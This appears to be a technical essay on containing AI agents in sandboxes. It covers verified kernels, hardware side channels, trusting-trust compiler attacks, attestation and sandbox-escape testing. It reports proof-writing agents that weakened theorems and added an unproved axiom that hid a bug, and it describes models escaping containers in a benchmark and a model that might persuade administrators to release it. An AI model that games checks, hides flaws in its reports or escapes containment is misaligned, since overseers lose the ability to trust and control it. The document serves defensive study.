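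Agents may also make proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6's source can alter the whole compiled kernel and break proofs throughout the project. An agent repaired them within several hours each time. This matters for a sandbox because the operator shouldn't have to choose between installing a security fix and keeping the proof.

Tests on seL4 show that current models can still struggle with proofs. In one example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but misused one of the project's specialised proof commands. The xv6 agents had advantages because they could check their work repeatedly, share notes and get new directions from the researchers.

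Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents needed help because, although good at completing proofs, they were poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency. Several times an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to its goal. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with more precise instructions.

Some agents made a proof easier by changing what it proved. One altered the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. Another problem was that the crash-recovery theorem assumed every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover recovery from a real crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They later proved a version that uses the disk as the crash left it.

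### What remains to be trusted

A proof assistant can't detect a mistake like the fresh disk, because the proof was a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People have to read the theorem and every definition it relies on. They also have to check where the proof stops:

| Kernel | Main properties proved | Lowest level of code covered | Main gaps and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Compiled code, in some configurations | Hardware, start-up code, unverified configurations |
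| Nitro Isolation Engine | The same three, for the covered operations | Rust source code | Compiler, hardware, device management, virtual interrupt controller |
| xv6 | Kernel safety, file-system consistency, the output of certain programs | Compiled code | Hardware model; no proof of noninterference or continued progress |

The hardware model is one of the larger assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model and found a mistake in it because the mistake blocked their proof. The model allowed one processor core to restore a page-table entry that another core had just cleared. On a real machine, a program could use the restored entry to reach memory the kernel had taken away.

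The opposite mistake, where the model leaves out something that real processors do, is more dangerous because the proof may go through without any warning. To look for such mistakes, the researchers ran short test programs on an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and checked that the model allowed every result they observed. These tests can't cover everything a processor might do, but they are direct evidence about an assumption that would otherwise rest on the manual.

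Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Developers had tested xv6 only on the QEMU emulator, which by default updates certain page-table bits automatically. Under the RISC-V specification, a processor should initially leave these updates to the kernel, but xv6 could not perform them. The kernel worked in every test but would have failed on a processor that followed the specification.

A confidentiality proof also depends on its definition of what a guest can observe. If that definition leaves out time, the proof can be valid even though a guest can infer secrets from delays. AWS deals with some of these leaks through the design of its servers. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes giving a fixed-performance instance its own processor cores and memory.

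The proof assistant also becomes a trusted component, but most of its code doesn't have to be correct because only a small core can accept a theorem. Search tools and AI agents can suggest any steps, and the core rejects the invalid ones. Reviewers still need to list the axioms behind a theorem, since the core accepts axioms without proof. For xv6, listing them takes 17 of the 81 minutes needed to build and check the whole development on a 24-core machine.

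A second proof assistant can reduce the reliance on the first. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, the researchers had an agent translate it into Lean, so a false theorem would now have to get past the cores of both. The translation also exposed a bug in the tool that converts the RISC-V model into Lean, which shows that this tool has to be trusted as well. Independent checking is especially worthwhile when AI agents write the proofs, because an agent that tries thousands of variations until the checker accepts one is more likely to stumble on a flaw in the checker than a person trying to understand why the theorem is true.

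### Does a proof only move the trust?

One objection to proof is that it replaces one thing to trust with several others, and the figures for xv6 partly support this. Instead of trusting 6,657 lines of kernel code, a reviewer has to trust 4,627 lines of definitions behind the main theorem and 21,212 lines of processor model, and few people can read either.

Verification makes the assumptions behind a containment claim more explicit but doesn't always reduce their number, though its defenders usually argue that it does both. Without a proof, the claim depends on the kernel and the hardware being correct. A proof replaces those two assumptions with four: the right theorem, an accurate hardware model, a sound proof assistant and hardware without manufacturing faults.

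The new assumptions a proof introduces are easier to check. A person who reviews kernel code by hand also relies on a model of the processor, but it is in their head, where nobody can test it. Many projects can share a written model and correct its mistakes. It is also easier to judge whether "no page has two owners" is the right rule than to confirm that every possible ordering of operations on eight cores obeys it. Several of the xv6 bugs involved operations that looked correct on their own and failed only when they overlapped.

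The benefit still depends on how reliable the new assumptions are. At the illustrative rate used earlier, an unproved kernel of 10,000 lines has a 90 per cent chance of having no exploitable flaw. Suppose the whole kernel is proved correct, with a 98 per cent chance that the theorem is right, a 98 per cent chance that the hardware model is accurate and a 99.9 per cent chance that the proof assistant is sound. If these are independent, the combined chance is about 96 per cent. If the first two are only 95 per cent, the combined chance is about 90 per cent, which is no better than without the proof.

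For an unproved kernel of 100,000 lines, the chance at the same rate is only 37 per cent, so a proof would help much more, provided its specification stayed simple enough to review. Nobody has shown that agents can verify a kernel that large, but xv6 suggests that proofs could extend beyond the lower kernel. A supervisor like Airlock's could eventually run on a small verified kernel instead of a full Linux.

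The list of trusted components needs separate entries for the theorem, the hardware model and the proof assistant, and for the compiler if the proof stops at source code. Any operation the proof doesn't cover should stay on the list as unproved code.

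## Trust in firmware, hardware and build tools, and where the regress stops

A proof about a lower kernel assumes that the processor behaves as the proof's model describes. The processor depends on code stored inside it, on firmware elsewhere in the machine and on the factory that made it, and the compiled kernel depends on the tools that produced it. People need a reason to trust each of these, and that reason usually depends on something else they must also trust.

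### Why a layer can't check itself

Number a machine's layers upwards from the hardware, which is layer 0. Let Cᵢ mean that layer i works as specified, and Gᵢ that the software above can rely on it. By the rule of dependence,

Gᵢ holds only if Cᵢ and Gᵢ₋₁ hold

Applying this rule to each layer in turn gives

Gₙ holds only if Cₙ and Cₙ₋₁ and … and C₀ hold

Proving a kernel correct establishes one of these conditions and leaves the others as they were.

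A layer can't prove that it hasn't been tampered with. If a reviewer requests a checksum of a kernel's code from the kernel itself, to compare with the published value, an intact kernel returns the right number. A compromised kernel can return the same number, because the attacker controls what it reports. A lower layer could read the kernel's memory and compute the checksum instead, but the reviewer then has to trust that layer. The hardware is the lowest layer, so the reasons for trusting it have to come from outside the machine.

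Build tools create a separate regress. The compiler that built the supervisor was itself built from source code by an earlier compiler, and so on back to a program that somebody wrote directly in machine code. The layers beneath the supervisor can interfere with it while it runs, but a compiler acts only once, perhaps years earlier on another machine.

Each regress needs its own remedy. Moving the supervisor to a separate machine protects it from the agent's processor but not from a malicious compiler that built the software on both machines. Rebuilding the supervisor with a different compiler does not protect it from a faulty processor.

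### The layers below the kernel

Intel and AMD processors have a system management mode, in which firmware handles jobs such as power control. The processor suspends the kernel or hypervisor to run this firmware, which can generally read and change the memory of the software it interrupts. *SKYFALL*, which became public in November 2026, found that AMD processors could leak this mode's protected memory to privileged software.

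Servers also contain management processors, small computers with their own software. One kind lets administrators restart a server or replace its firmware remotely. Another, inside AMD's processor chips, sets up the protection for confidential VMs. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 finding that this security processor could fail to set up the protection properly, which let a malicious host read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates for several generations of processors.

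AMD's threat model had treated the motherboard's firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. The attack worked through that firmware, so the firmware was in fact part of the trusted computing base until AMD fixed the flaw.

Microcode is code inside the processor that determines how some instructions work. Malicious microcode could change the result of a privilege check, and no software above it could reliably detect the change. The Skyfall researchers recovered decrypted microcode updates that AMD's processors should have kept secret. Reading updates is less serious than altering them, since it does not by itself let an attacker install a different one.

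Processor makers also use microcode to repair chips they have already sold. *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a processor flaw let a malicious host run its own code inside AMD's confidential VMs. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before researchers published it. Operators who install such an update fix a known flaw but have to trust new code from the maker that they usually cannot read.

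Network cards, disks and GPUs have their own firmware. A disk's firmware can return an altered program, and a network card's can copy or change unencrypted traffic. The IOMMU limits which memory these devices can reach but can't verify that the data they return is genuine. The touchscreen flaw mentioned earlier shows that an attacker can sometimes replace firmware from higher-level software.

The memory chips hold the page tables and keys that the other layers use. Anyone who can alter those chips, or the data travelling to and from them, might be able to change what the processor enforces. Confidential VMs encrypt their memory partly for this reason, but in 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server's memory extract secrets that confidential computing was meant to protect. Intel and AMD responded that their technologies are not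 designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

Unmitigated Risk presents TEE.fail as confirmation of a rule Microsoft published in 2000, that a computer is no longer yours if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. The makers' position is reasonable as long as customers know about it. A customer who wants protection from the cloud company's own staff can't rely on encrypted memory alone. An agent can't open a server by itself, so for containment, physical access matters mainly if the agent has a human accomplice or can persuade a technician to help.

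### Leaks between guest and host

A guest and its host often share a processor's caches and its branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instructions a program will run next. To save time, the processor runs the predicted instructions early and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work can still leave traces in the caches, and another program may be able to infer secrets from the resulting delays. Such leaks, through timing or another side effect, are called side channels. They let an agent read data without permission but not change it, although an agent that learns an access key may be able to use that key to change data elsewhere.

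Processor makers try to separate or clear the branch predictor's contents when the processor switches between programs. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack which showed that this separation was incomplete and that a guest could read the memory of the host program running its virtual machine. They found that the predictor on every AMD Zen processor couldn't distinguish guest code from host code (quoted in Openwall, 2025).

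The attack leaked 32 bytes per second and obtained a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. Such keys are commonly 32 bytes long and would take one second to read at that rate, so most of the time presumably went on preparing the attack and finding the key. An agent that ran for a day at the same rate could read about 2.8 megabytes, which is a small fraction of the host's memory but enough to hold many keys.

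Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing protections can deal with the problem and tells customers to install Linux updates. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the updated kernel clears the predictor after running a potentially malicious guest, before returning to the host program that manages it. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes the affected Intel processors as older models, but the kernel documentation also lists some from the Alder Lake generation onwards. The kernel's list is more specific, so operators should check it.

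The security company Kaspersky considers a real-world attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because confidential VMs encrypt their secrets. That is less reassuring for a sandbox that runs one agent for days in ordinary virtual machines, because the agent has time for slow attacks and can already run programs on the target machine. The Linux fix still protects the host if the operator has installed it.

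VUSec's *Training Solo*, also from 2025, reports two Intel hardware flaws that again let data leak from host to guest, despite the protections meant to separate them. Its fastest demonstration read kernel memory at 17 kilobytes per second, more than 500 times the rate of VMScape, though the two attacks worked in different settings.

More findings followed in 2026. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* describes TONTOU, which exploited a brief gap in some of these defences and read protected memory at about five bytes per second. AMD released a kernel patch, but Intel planned no further protection, arguing that a real attack would depend on too many conditions. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports another leak that affects language runtimes as well as kernels, so a sandbox that relies on a runtime for isolation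 may also be exposed. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) says Google's customers had to update their virtual machines' operating systems, then stop and restart the machines.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examines the software that enforces the isolation of Intel's confidential VMs. Its reviewers suspected that a guest could read memory belonging to the software beneath it, but their test did not produce a leak, and Intel confirmed that the processor stops speculative execution at the relevant point. The reviewers still recommended reducing the software's attack surface. Although testing can rule out a particular suspected leak, it cannot rule out every effect that a processor's shared circuits might have on one another.

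VMScape matters most for an agent in an ordinary virtual machine, because the attack can start inside a guest. An agent would have to take over the host before it could use Fabricked or StackWarp. The same is true of Mior and Skyfall, which exposed data in AMD's confidential VMs, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

A design like Airlock relies on confidential VMs to protect its supervisor in exactly that situation. Airlock uses Arm's technology, so the findings about AMD don't directly apply to it. But they are only weak evidence that Arm's version is safer, since even Airlock's researchers had no commercial processor to test it on.

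### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler can hide malicious code that appears in no source file. It begins with programs that print their own source code. Such a program can also include any amount of extra text and print that too.

Thompson then showed that a compiler can contain information missing from its source. C programmers write the vertical tab character as \v, and the compiler has to translate this into the number 11. In his example, the programmer first puts 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v correctly. From then on, each compiler passes the number to the next, although it no longer appears in the source.

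Thompson combined these ideas in an attack on Unix's login program:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that when the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler and restores the original source.

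Anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another malicious compiler, which also adds the secret password to the login program. Reviewers can read all the source code of both programs without finding anything wrong.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have planted the attack in an assembler, a loader or microcode instead, and that it becomes harder to detect at lower levels. His conclusion is too strong as practical advice, since nobody can create a processor, a kernel and a compiler alone. But it does show that reviewing a sandbox's source code isn't enough to establish what the compiled sandbox will do.

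A 1974 Air Force review of the Multics operating system had already described a self-preserving compiler attack. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that Thompson's version subverted another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's paper demonstrates a way to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code, and T a different compiler that can also compile s. The test has four steps:

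1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the compiler can reproduce itself, but a malicious compiler can pass this step too.
2. Compile s with T to produce B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B₁, to produce B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ will usually look different from A because T translates programs differently. But if A is a faithful build of s, the two should behave the same way and produce the same output from the same input, so B₂ should be identical to A. If A contains hidden code, B₂ will lack it and the two will differ. The malicious compiler can't interfere because steps 2 and 3 never run it.

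The method depends on four assumptions. The tester needs a trustworthy way to obtain A and s, and the second compiler, the comparison program and the machines that run them must not contain an attack that affects the result. The compilers must agree on what s means. Compiler options and other relevant inputs must match. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input.

T could contain malicious code for attacking some other program, so long as that code doesn't affect this test. Wheeler recommends choosing a second compiler with a separate history, ideally one that predates A, because its developers are unlikely to have prepared an attack on a compiler that didn't yet exist.

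Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used compiler GCC as T. The first comparison failed because of two ordinary bugs, not an attack. One made tcc choose unnecessarily long instructions, and the other left two unused bytes with unpredictable values. After he corrected for them, the results matched exactly. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, which can take considerable work, but does not by itself prove malice.

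A match shows only that this copy of A corresponds to s. The source may still contain mistakes or openly malicious code, so someone has to read it. Wheeler compares the evidence to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because its strength depends on how unlikely both compilers are to contain the same attack. His doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), develops the argument at greater length.

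### Build tools other than compilers

A tampered tool that edits finished programs can be as dangerous as a tampered compiler. In a test on NixOS, a Linux distribution, one such tool could spread hidden code to 3,790 of 3,791 command-line programs built from unmodified source (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*).

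The result also shows a gap in reproducible builds, in which separate builders compile the same source and check that their programs are identical. According to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), the Tor Browser's developers adopted this practice partly because they feared targeted attacks on their users. Comparing the programs can reveal that somebody has altered one builder's machine, but if every builder starts with the same tampered utility, they all produce the same malicious program.

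Malka and colleagues say that diverse double-compiling also misses their attack, because it replaces the compiler but uses the same utility on both sides of the comparison. This is true when the test covers only the compiler. Wheeler had already warned that an attack could be in the assembler, linker or operating system, and suggested testing all the software on the machine. That broader test could expose the tampered utility if the rebuild used a separate set of tools, though it would take far more work than checking one compiler.

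Another approach is to start with less compiled code. Every Linux distribution begins with some existing programs, because it needs a compiler to build its compiler. Developers of the Guix distribution reduced this initial set to a few hundred bytes, which a person can examine by hand instead of trusting a ready-made compiler, and build the rest of the toolchain from readable source. The build still runs on a kernel and a processor, so those must still be trusted.

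### Stopping at physical separation

A builder can end part of the regress by running two components on separate hardware, which makes Rushby's imaginary locked boxes real. A supervisor on its own computer has its own memory, caches and branch predictor, so the agent can't attack it through shared circuits. The agent can still send it malicious messages, and both computers may contain chips with the same flaw.

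Partial separation costs less than full separation. Unmitigated Risk describes a signing service that uses AWS's Nitro Enclaves because their dedicated processor cores and memory remove many opportunities for leaks. The service keeps its long-lived keys in separate tamper-resistant devices. AWS still controls the server, but taking over the server wouldn't be enough to copy those keys.

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes the fullest design of this kind for AI, intended for models that might deliberately try to escape. The design has two kinds of processor core: model cores, which run only the AI model's code, and hypervisor cores, which run only the supervising software. The model cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, clear its caches and predictors, or turn it off.

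The model and the hypervisor still share one area of memory for requests to outside devices. To use the network or a GPU, the model writes a request there and signals a hypervisor core, which checks the request, operates the device and writes back the result. The hypervisor therefore has to read data that the model controls, and a bug in the code that reads it could let the model compromise the hypervisor.

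This separation makes some virtualisation features unnecessary. Model cores don't need second-stage page tables, because they have no path to the memory those tables would protect. The hypervisor doesn't have to share cores among guests or emulate the interrupts that a normal virtual machine needs. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small enough for formal verification.

Keeping it that small may be difficult. The hypervisor has to control every device itself, so it needs drivers for network cards, disks and GPUs, and drivers are often large. GPUs do most of a large model's computing, yet the paper's list of trusted components omits them and their firmware. The model may also run slowly if the hypervisor has to check every GPU request. Nobody can measure this yet, because the proposal has no prototype, and building one would require new processor chips.

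Guillotine has six levels of restriction. The first lets the model use its permitted connections, the second adds limits on them, and the third blocks them all. The fourth turns off every core and physically disconnects the cables, the fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the facility. If the hypervisor and the administrators' control machine stop receiving regular signals from each other, the system goes offline automatically.

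Seven administrators share control. At least five must agree to loosen the restrictions, but any three can tighten them. A model would have to corrupt five administrators either to win its release or to stop the others from shutting it down, because corrupting only four would leave three who could still act. If the model had an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each administrator, its chance of persuading at least five would be about 1 in 5,700.

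Real administrators talk to one another and may hear the same persuasive argument, so the true chance could be much higher. The low threshold for tightening also creates a risk. At the same illustrative rate, the chance that at least three administrators come under the model's influence is about 1 in 39, and the paper's rule lets three administrators order even the destruction of the facility. An operator would be wise to require more votes for irreversible steps.

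Mickens and colleagues also include a misbehaviour detector in the trusted computing base but leave its design open. Separate cores protect the detector from tampering but don't make its judgements correct, so the model can still cause harm through a permitted connection if the detector misses it. Guillotine is therefore more convincing as a defence against attacks on the hypervisor than against misuse of the access the operator grants.

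### Stopping at a proof

If there is a proof about a component, a builder can stop at trusting the theorem and the proof checker, instead of having to trust the component's programmers. The proof takes specialists or AI agents a lot of work, and more whenever the code changes.

A proof about compiled code, like the one for xv6, also removes the need to trust the kernel's compiler. But the proof checker is itself a compiled program, and a malicious compiler could have altered it to accept false proofs. A second proof assistant guards against this only if it was built with different tools.

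The regress is harder to stop at the hardware. Engineers can prove that a processor's design follows its specification, but that proof can't show that the factory built the chip accurately or that nobody has tampered with it since. A kernel proof that leaves out timing would also hold on a processor with the leak that VMScape exploited.

### Stopping at agreement

Diverse double-compiling relies on agreement between independently made components, and the same idea can work while a sandbox is running. For example, two supervisors running different software on processors from different makers could check each network request, and a simple gate could let the request through only if both approved. An attacker would then have to defeat either both supervisors or the gate.

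This needs at least twice as much hardware and two programs that interpret the policy the same way. Any disagreement blocks the agent until someone works out which program is wrong. The gate also becomes a trusted component, though it can be much simpler than either supervisor.

Requiring two supervisors to agree protects integrity better than it protects secrecy. If both hold the same access key, an attacker who takes over either one can steal the key without involving the other, so the second supervisor adds another place to steal it from. Builders can avoid this by storing the key on neither machine, or by splitting it so that each use requires both.

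Chips are harder to compare than programs. Two files are the same if all their bits match, but Wheeler notes that nobody has a comparably simple test for hardware. Two processors can give the same answers in every test performed and still respond differently to an input nobody tried. Buying from different makers helps, but those makers may use the same factory, design tools or licensed circuits.

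### Stopping at a written assumption

Every sandbox depends on some assumption its builders can't check. Writing the assumption down takes almost no effort and doesn't make the machine safer by itself, but it lets other people challenge it, as with Anderson's remark about hardware, and notice when it stops being true.

Like a policy, an assumption has to be specific, so it should name a component and what that component must do. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example runs in a microVM and its supervisor has a separate machine. The last part of the list might read:

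| Assumption | Grounds for accepting it | What should reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The processor keeps the agent's guest out of the host's memory | The maker's updates are installed, and no unfixed guest-to-host flaw is known | A new finding about this processor model |
| The agent can't learn the supervisor's keys through shared circuits | The supervisor has its own machine | A decision to put both on one machine |
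| Nobody tampers physically with either machine | The room is locked, and the company controls who enters | A move to rented servers |
| The build tools add no hidden code to the supervisor | Independent builders using separate tools obtain the same program | A change of compiler or other build tool |
| The chips match their makers' designs | The company buys ordinary stock, and the makers can't easily predict who will use it | Evidence of tampering at a supplier |

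The assumption in the last row has the weakest grounds, and the company can do little to improve them. It is still a reasonable place to stop for most sandboxes, because an agent can't change the factory that made its processor and has easier targets in the host's software. A government protecting a very valuable model from another state might reject that assumption and pay for inspection or for chips from separate sources.

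The assumption about shared circuits is different, because a second computer costs little compared with the harm that stolen keys could cause. A builder who uses a single machine and accepts this assumption just to save that expense is stopping the regress too early.

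## Checking what is running and keeping the trusted part small

A review of the supervisor and its kernel applies only to the programs the reviewers read. The operator's machine may have started an older build, or one that somebody altered on disk. Querying the machine can't rule this out, because an altered kernel could report a false checksum for itself. The operator therefore needs a record of each program, taken before that program runs.

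### Measured boot

Measured boot makes this record while the machine starts. It uses a cryptographic hash, H, which turns any file into a short number in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same number. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps the record in a register. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only ask the chip to extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash:

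r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component))

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose a machine runs firmware F, boot loader L, lower kernel K and supervisor S, in that order, and the register starts at r₀ = 0:

1. A small program fixed in the hardware hashes F, extends the register to r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ H(F)), and starts F.
2. F hashes L, extends the register to r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(L)), and starts L.
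3. L hashes K, extends the register to r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(K)), and starts K.
4. K hashes S, extends the register to r₄ = H(r₃ ‖ H(S)), and starts S.

If an attacker has replaced L with a malicious loader, F records the malicious loader's hash before that loader runs. The loader can then record false hashes, for example by recording the genuine kernel's hash while starting a different kernel. But it can't bring the register to the expected r₄, because only a restart returns the register to zero, and without one the loader would have to find an input that makes H produce a value fixed in advance. Nothing measures the first program, so it has to be on the list of trusted components.

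The final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the separate hashes. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the log and check that it ends at r₄. The log should also cover settings, because otherwise a genuine supervisor with a policy file that permits every address would leave the same record as one with the right policy.

Measured boot doesn't stop anything from starting. Secure boot does refuse software without an approved signature, but it accepts any signed version that nobody has revoked, including one with a known flaw.

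### The attestation report

Someone outside the machine has to receive the record and act on it. Suppose a key server on another machine holds the supervisor's access keys and should release them only to the reviewed software:

1. The key server sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, using a private key that stays inside the chip.
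3. The key server checks the signature, and checks the certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for the signing key.
4. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent. An attacker therefore can't reuse a report from a time when the machine was healthy.
5. It compares the register values with its approved values and releases the access keys only if they match.

A compromised machine could pass the request to a healthy one and present the healthy machine's report as its own. To prevent this, the supervisor creates a new pair of encryption keys and has a hash of the public key included in the signed report. The key server encrypts the access keys with that public key, so only the software that the report describes can read them. Reports from Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs have 64 bytes for this purpose. They also describe the guest's initial memory directly, without the host's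 boot loader and kernel in the chain.

For any property that depends on this check, the trusted computing base also includes the key server, its table of approved values and the chip's signing key. The signing key is the hardest of these to protect, because a flaw like Fabricked or a physical attack could let an attacker produce false reports that pass every step of the check.

### Late launch

The value r₄ depends on the firmware and the boot loader, which are large and vary between server models. A firmware update changes the expected r₄ even if the kernel and supervisor stay the same. Reviewers also have to trust all this early code merely because it ran first.

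Late launch starts a new chain of measurements after the machine is already running. In Intel's version, Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), ordinary software first places the lower kernel in memory along with a small module signed by Intel. It then executes a special instruction, and the processor does the following:

1. It halts its other cores and blocks interruptions.
2. It resets a separate group of TPM registers to zero. An ordinary start leaves these registers with every bit set to one, and software has no other way to zero them, so earlier code can't fake a late launch.
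3. It checks Intel's signature on the module, records the module's hash and runs the module in protected memory.
4. The module checks the hardware's configuration, including whether devices can write to the lower kernel's memory. It then records the lower kernel's hash and starts it.

In simplified form, with M for Intel's module, the new record is

s₁ = H(0 ‖ H(M)), s₂ = H(s₁ ‖ H(K))

F and L no longer appear. On an Intel machine with a design like HypSec's, reviewers would no longer have to assume that Linux was uncompromised until it installed the core, because a tampered core would have a different hash.

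Leaving a program out of the record doesn't always remove it from the trusted computing base. For example, the firmware in system management mode is loaded before the late launch and keeps running afterwards with more privilege than the new kernel. In 2009 Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska showed that malicious code in this mode could survive a late launch and take over the hypervisor it had started. Intel's design allows for another monitor that confines this firmware, so an assessor should check whether the machine has one.

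### From a hash back to source code

The key server's table may contain the right hash for a program that nobody outside the supplier has read. Reviewers read source code, but the hash is computed from a compiled image. With reproducible builds, independent builders can compile the reviewed source and check that their image has the attested hash. If all their images do, the running program corresponds to that source, unless their tools share a hidden fault.

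Ordinary builds of the same source code often differ for harmless reasons. The compiler may insert the date or the name of the programmer's folder, or the build script may process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers remove these differences by using a constant date, sorting the files and recording the exact version of every tool.

A supplier could still give most customers the reviewed release and one customer a special version. A public log makes this harder to hide. The supplier enters the hash of every release, and customers accept only software whose hash is in the log. Many logs arrange the entries in a tree, hashing them in pairs and then hashing the results in pairs until one root hash remains. To prove that a release is included, the log's operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.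 A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. The operator could show different logs to different customers, so independent observers have to compare the root hashes they receive.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, combines attestation with a public log of server software. It runs AI requests too demanding for a user's device. Before sending a request, the device checks that the server's attested software appears in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production release so researchers can examine what the servers run.

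Outsiders still depend on Apple in several ways. Apple has published source code for only some of the components, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole image. It allowed itself up to 90 days to publish an image after logging it, and a user's device may trust the hash in the meantime. It also designs the chips that sign the reports. But because of the log, Apple would have to break or bypass the device's check to quietly run unlisted software for one user.

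An AI company could use the same arrangement for its supervisor. Publishing the software might help an agent search it for flaws, so the company could give the images and source code to outside auditors and publish only the hashes.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software a machine loaded but doesn't show that the software is correct. Paganini (2026) reports in *Januscape* that the KVM flaw of that name had been in the kernel since August 2010. For almost sixteen years, a host running an operator-approved kernel with this flaw could have passed every attestation check.

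Attestation describes the software as it was when it loaded. If an agent later exploits a flaw and changes the kernel in memory, the TPM's registers stay the same, because nothing measured the change. Even if the key server requests a new report with a new random number, it can still receive the approved values.

Restarting a machine regularly from a measured image removes changes that exist only in memory, but the agent can make them again through the same flaw. A lower kernel can stop an attacker from altering the upper kernel's code while it runs, but it may not detect an altered permission in the upper kernel's data, since that data changes constantly in normal use. Only tests, inspection and proof can address whether the approved software withstands attack.

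### Testing with agents that try to escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, 18 tasks in which a model tries to break out of a container and read a file outside it. In the first results, from March 2026, leading models escaped from most of the easier containers and none of the hardest. In an update later that year, Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. The researchers planted a known weakness in each container, so the results measure the models' skill, not how often real containers have such weaknesses.

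Each container ran inside a virtual machine, and the file was in that virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escaped the container was still separated from the real host by the hypervisor. The researchers relied on the hypervisor to keep the test safe and did not test escapes from it. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against relying on a badly configured or unpatched container, but it provides almost no evidence about microVMs.

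The outer layer also affected the results. During development, models found four unintended escape routes, two of them through default login settings in the virtual machine. The researchers discovered these routes by reading records of the successful runs, then closed them. Anyone who builds such a test should also list its trusted components, since inviting escapes puts unusual pressure on them.

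Escape attempts can fail for several reasons. In the longer runs, the sandbox crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, and the researchers counted these as failures because a crash would attract attention in real use. GPT-5.2 stopped trying before it had used up its budget in 92 per cent of its failures. Models also escaped more often when they could use more tokens (units of text), so a small budget can make a sandbox look stronger than it is.

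The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a chance p of escaping on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no escape in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times per task. If all five attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures with no successes.

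A test that finds no escapes also needs a control. Marchand and colleagues supplied a working solution for each task to confirm that an escape was possible and that the test would detect it. An operator can run the same check on a deliberately weakened copy of the sandbox.

### Bounties and the price of a flaw

Companies also pay outside researchers to attack their sandboxes. Google (2024) offered $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM virtual machine and less for partial results, such as $10,000 for a limited read of memory. Vercel (2026) ran a two-week programme in August for its Firecracker-based sandbox, paying up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total.

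Vercel's terms are a useful example because they specify the boundary under test. Vercel assumes that the attacker fully controls the guest's kernel. The terms cover escapes to the host and attacks on the network firewall, but not container escapes that reach only the guest. Before the programme, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested the sandbox with an open-weight model that had no safeguards. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for experiments and wrote a tool for feeding malformed inputs to programs.

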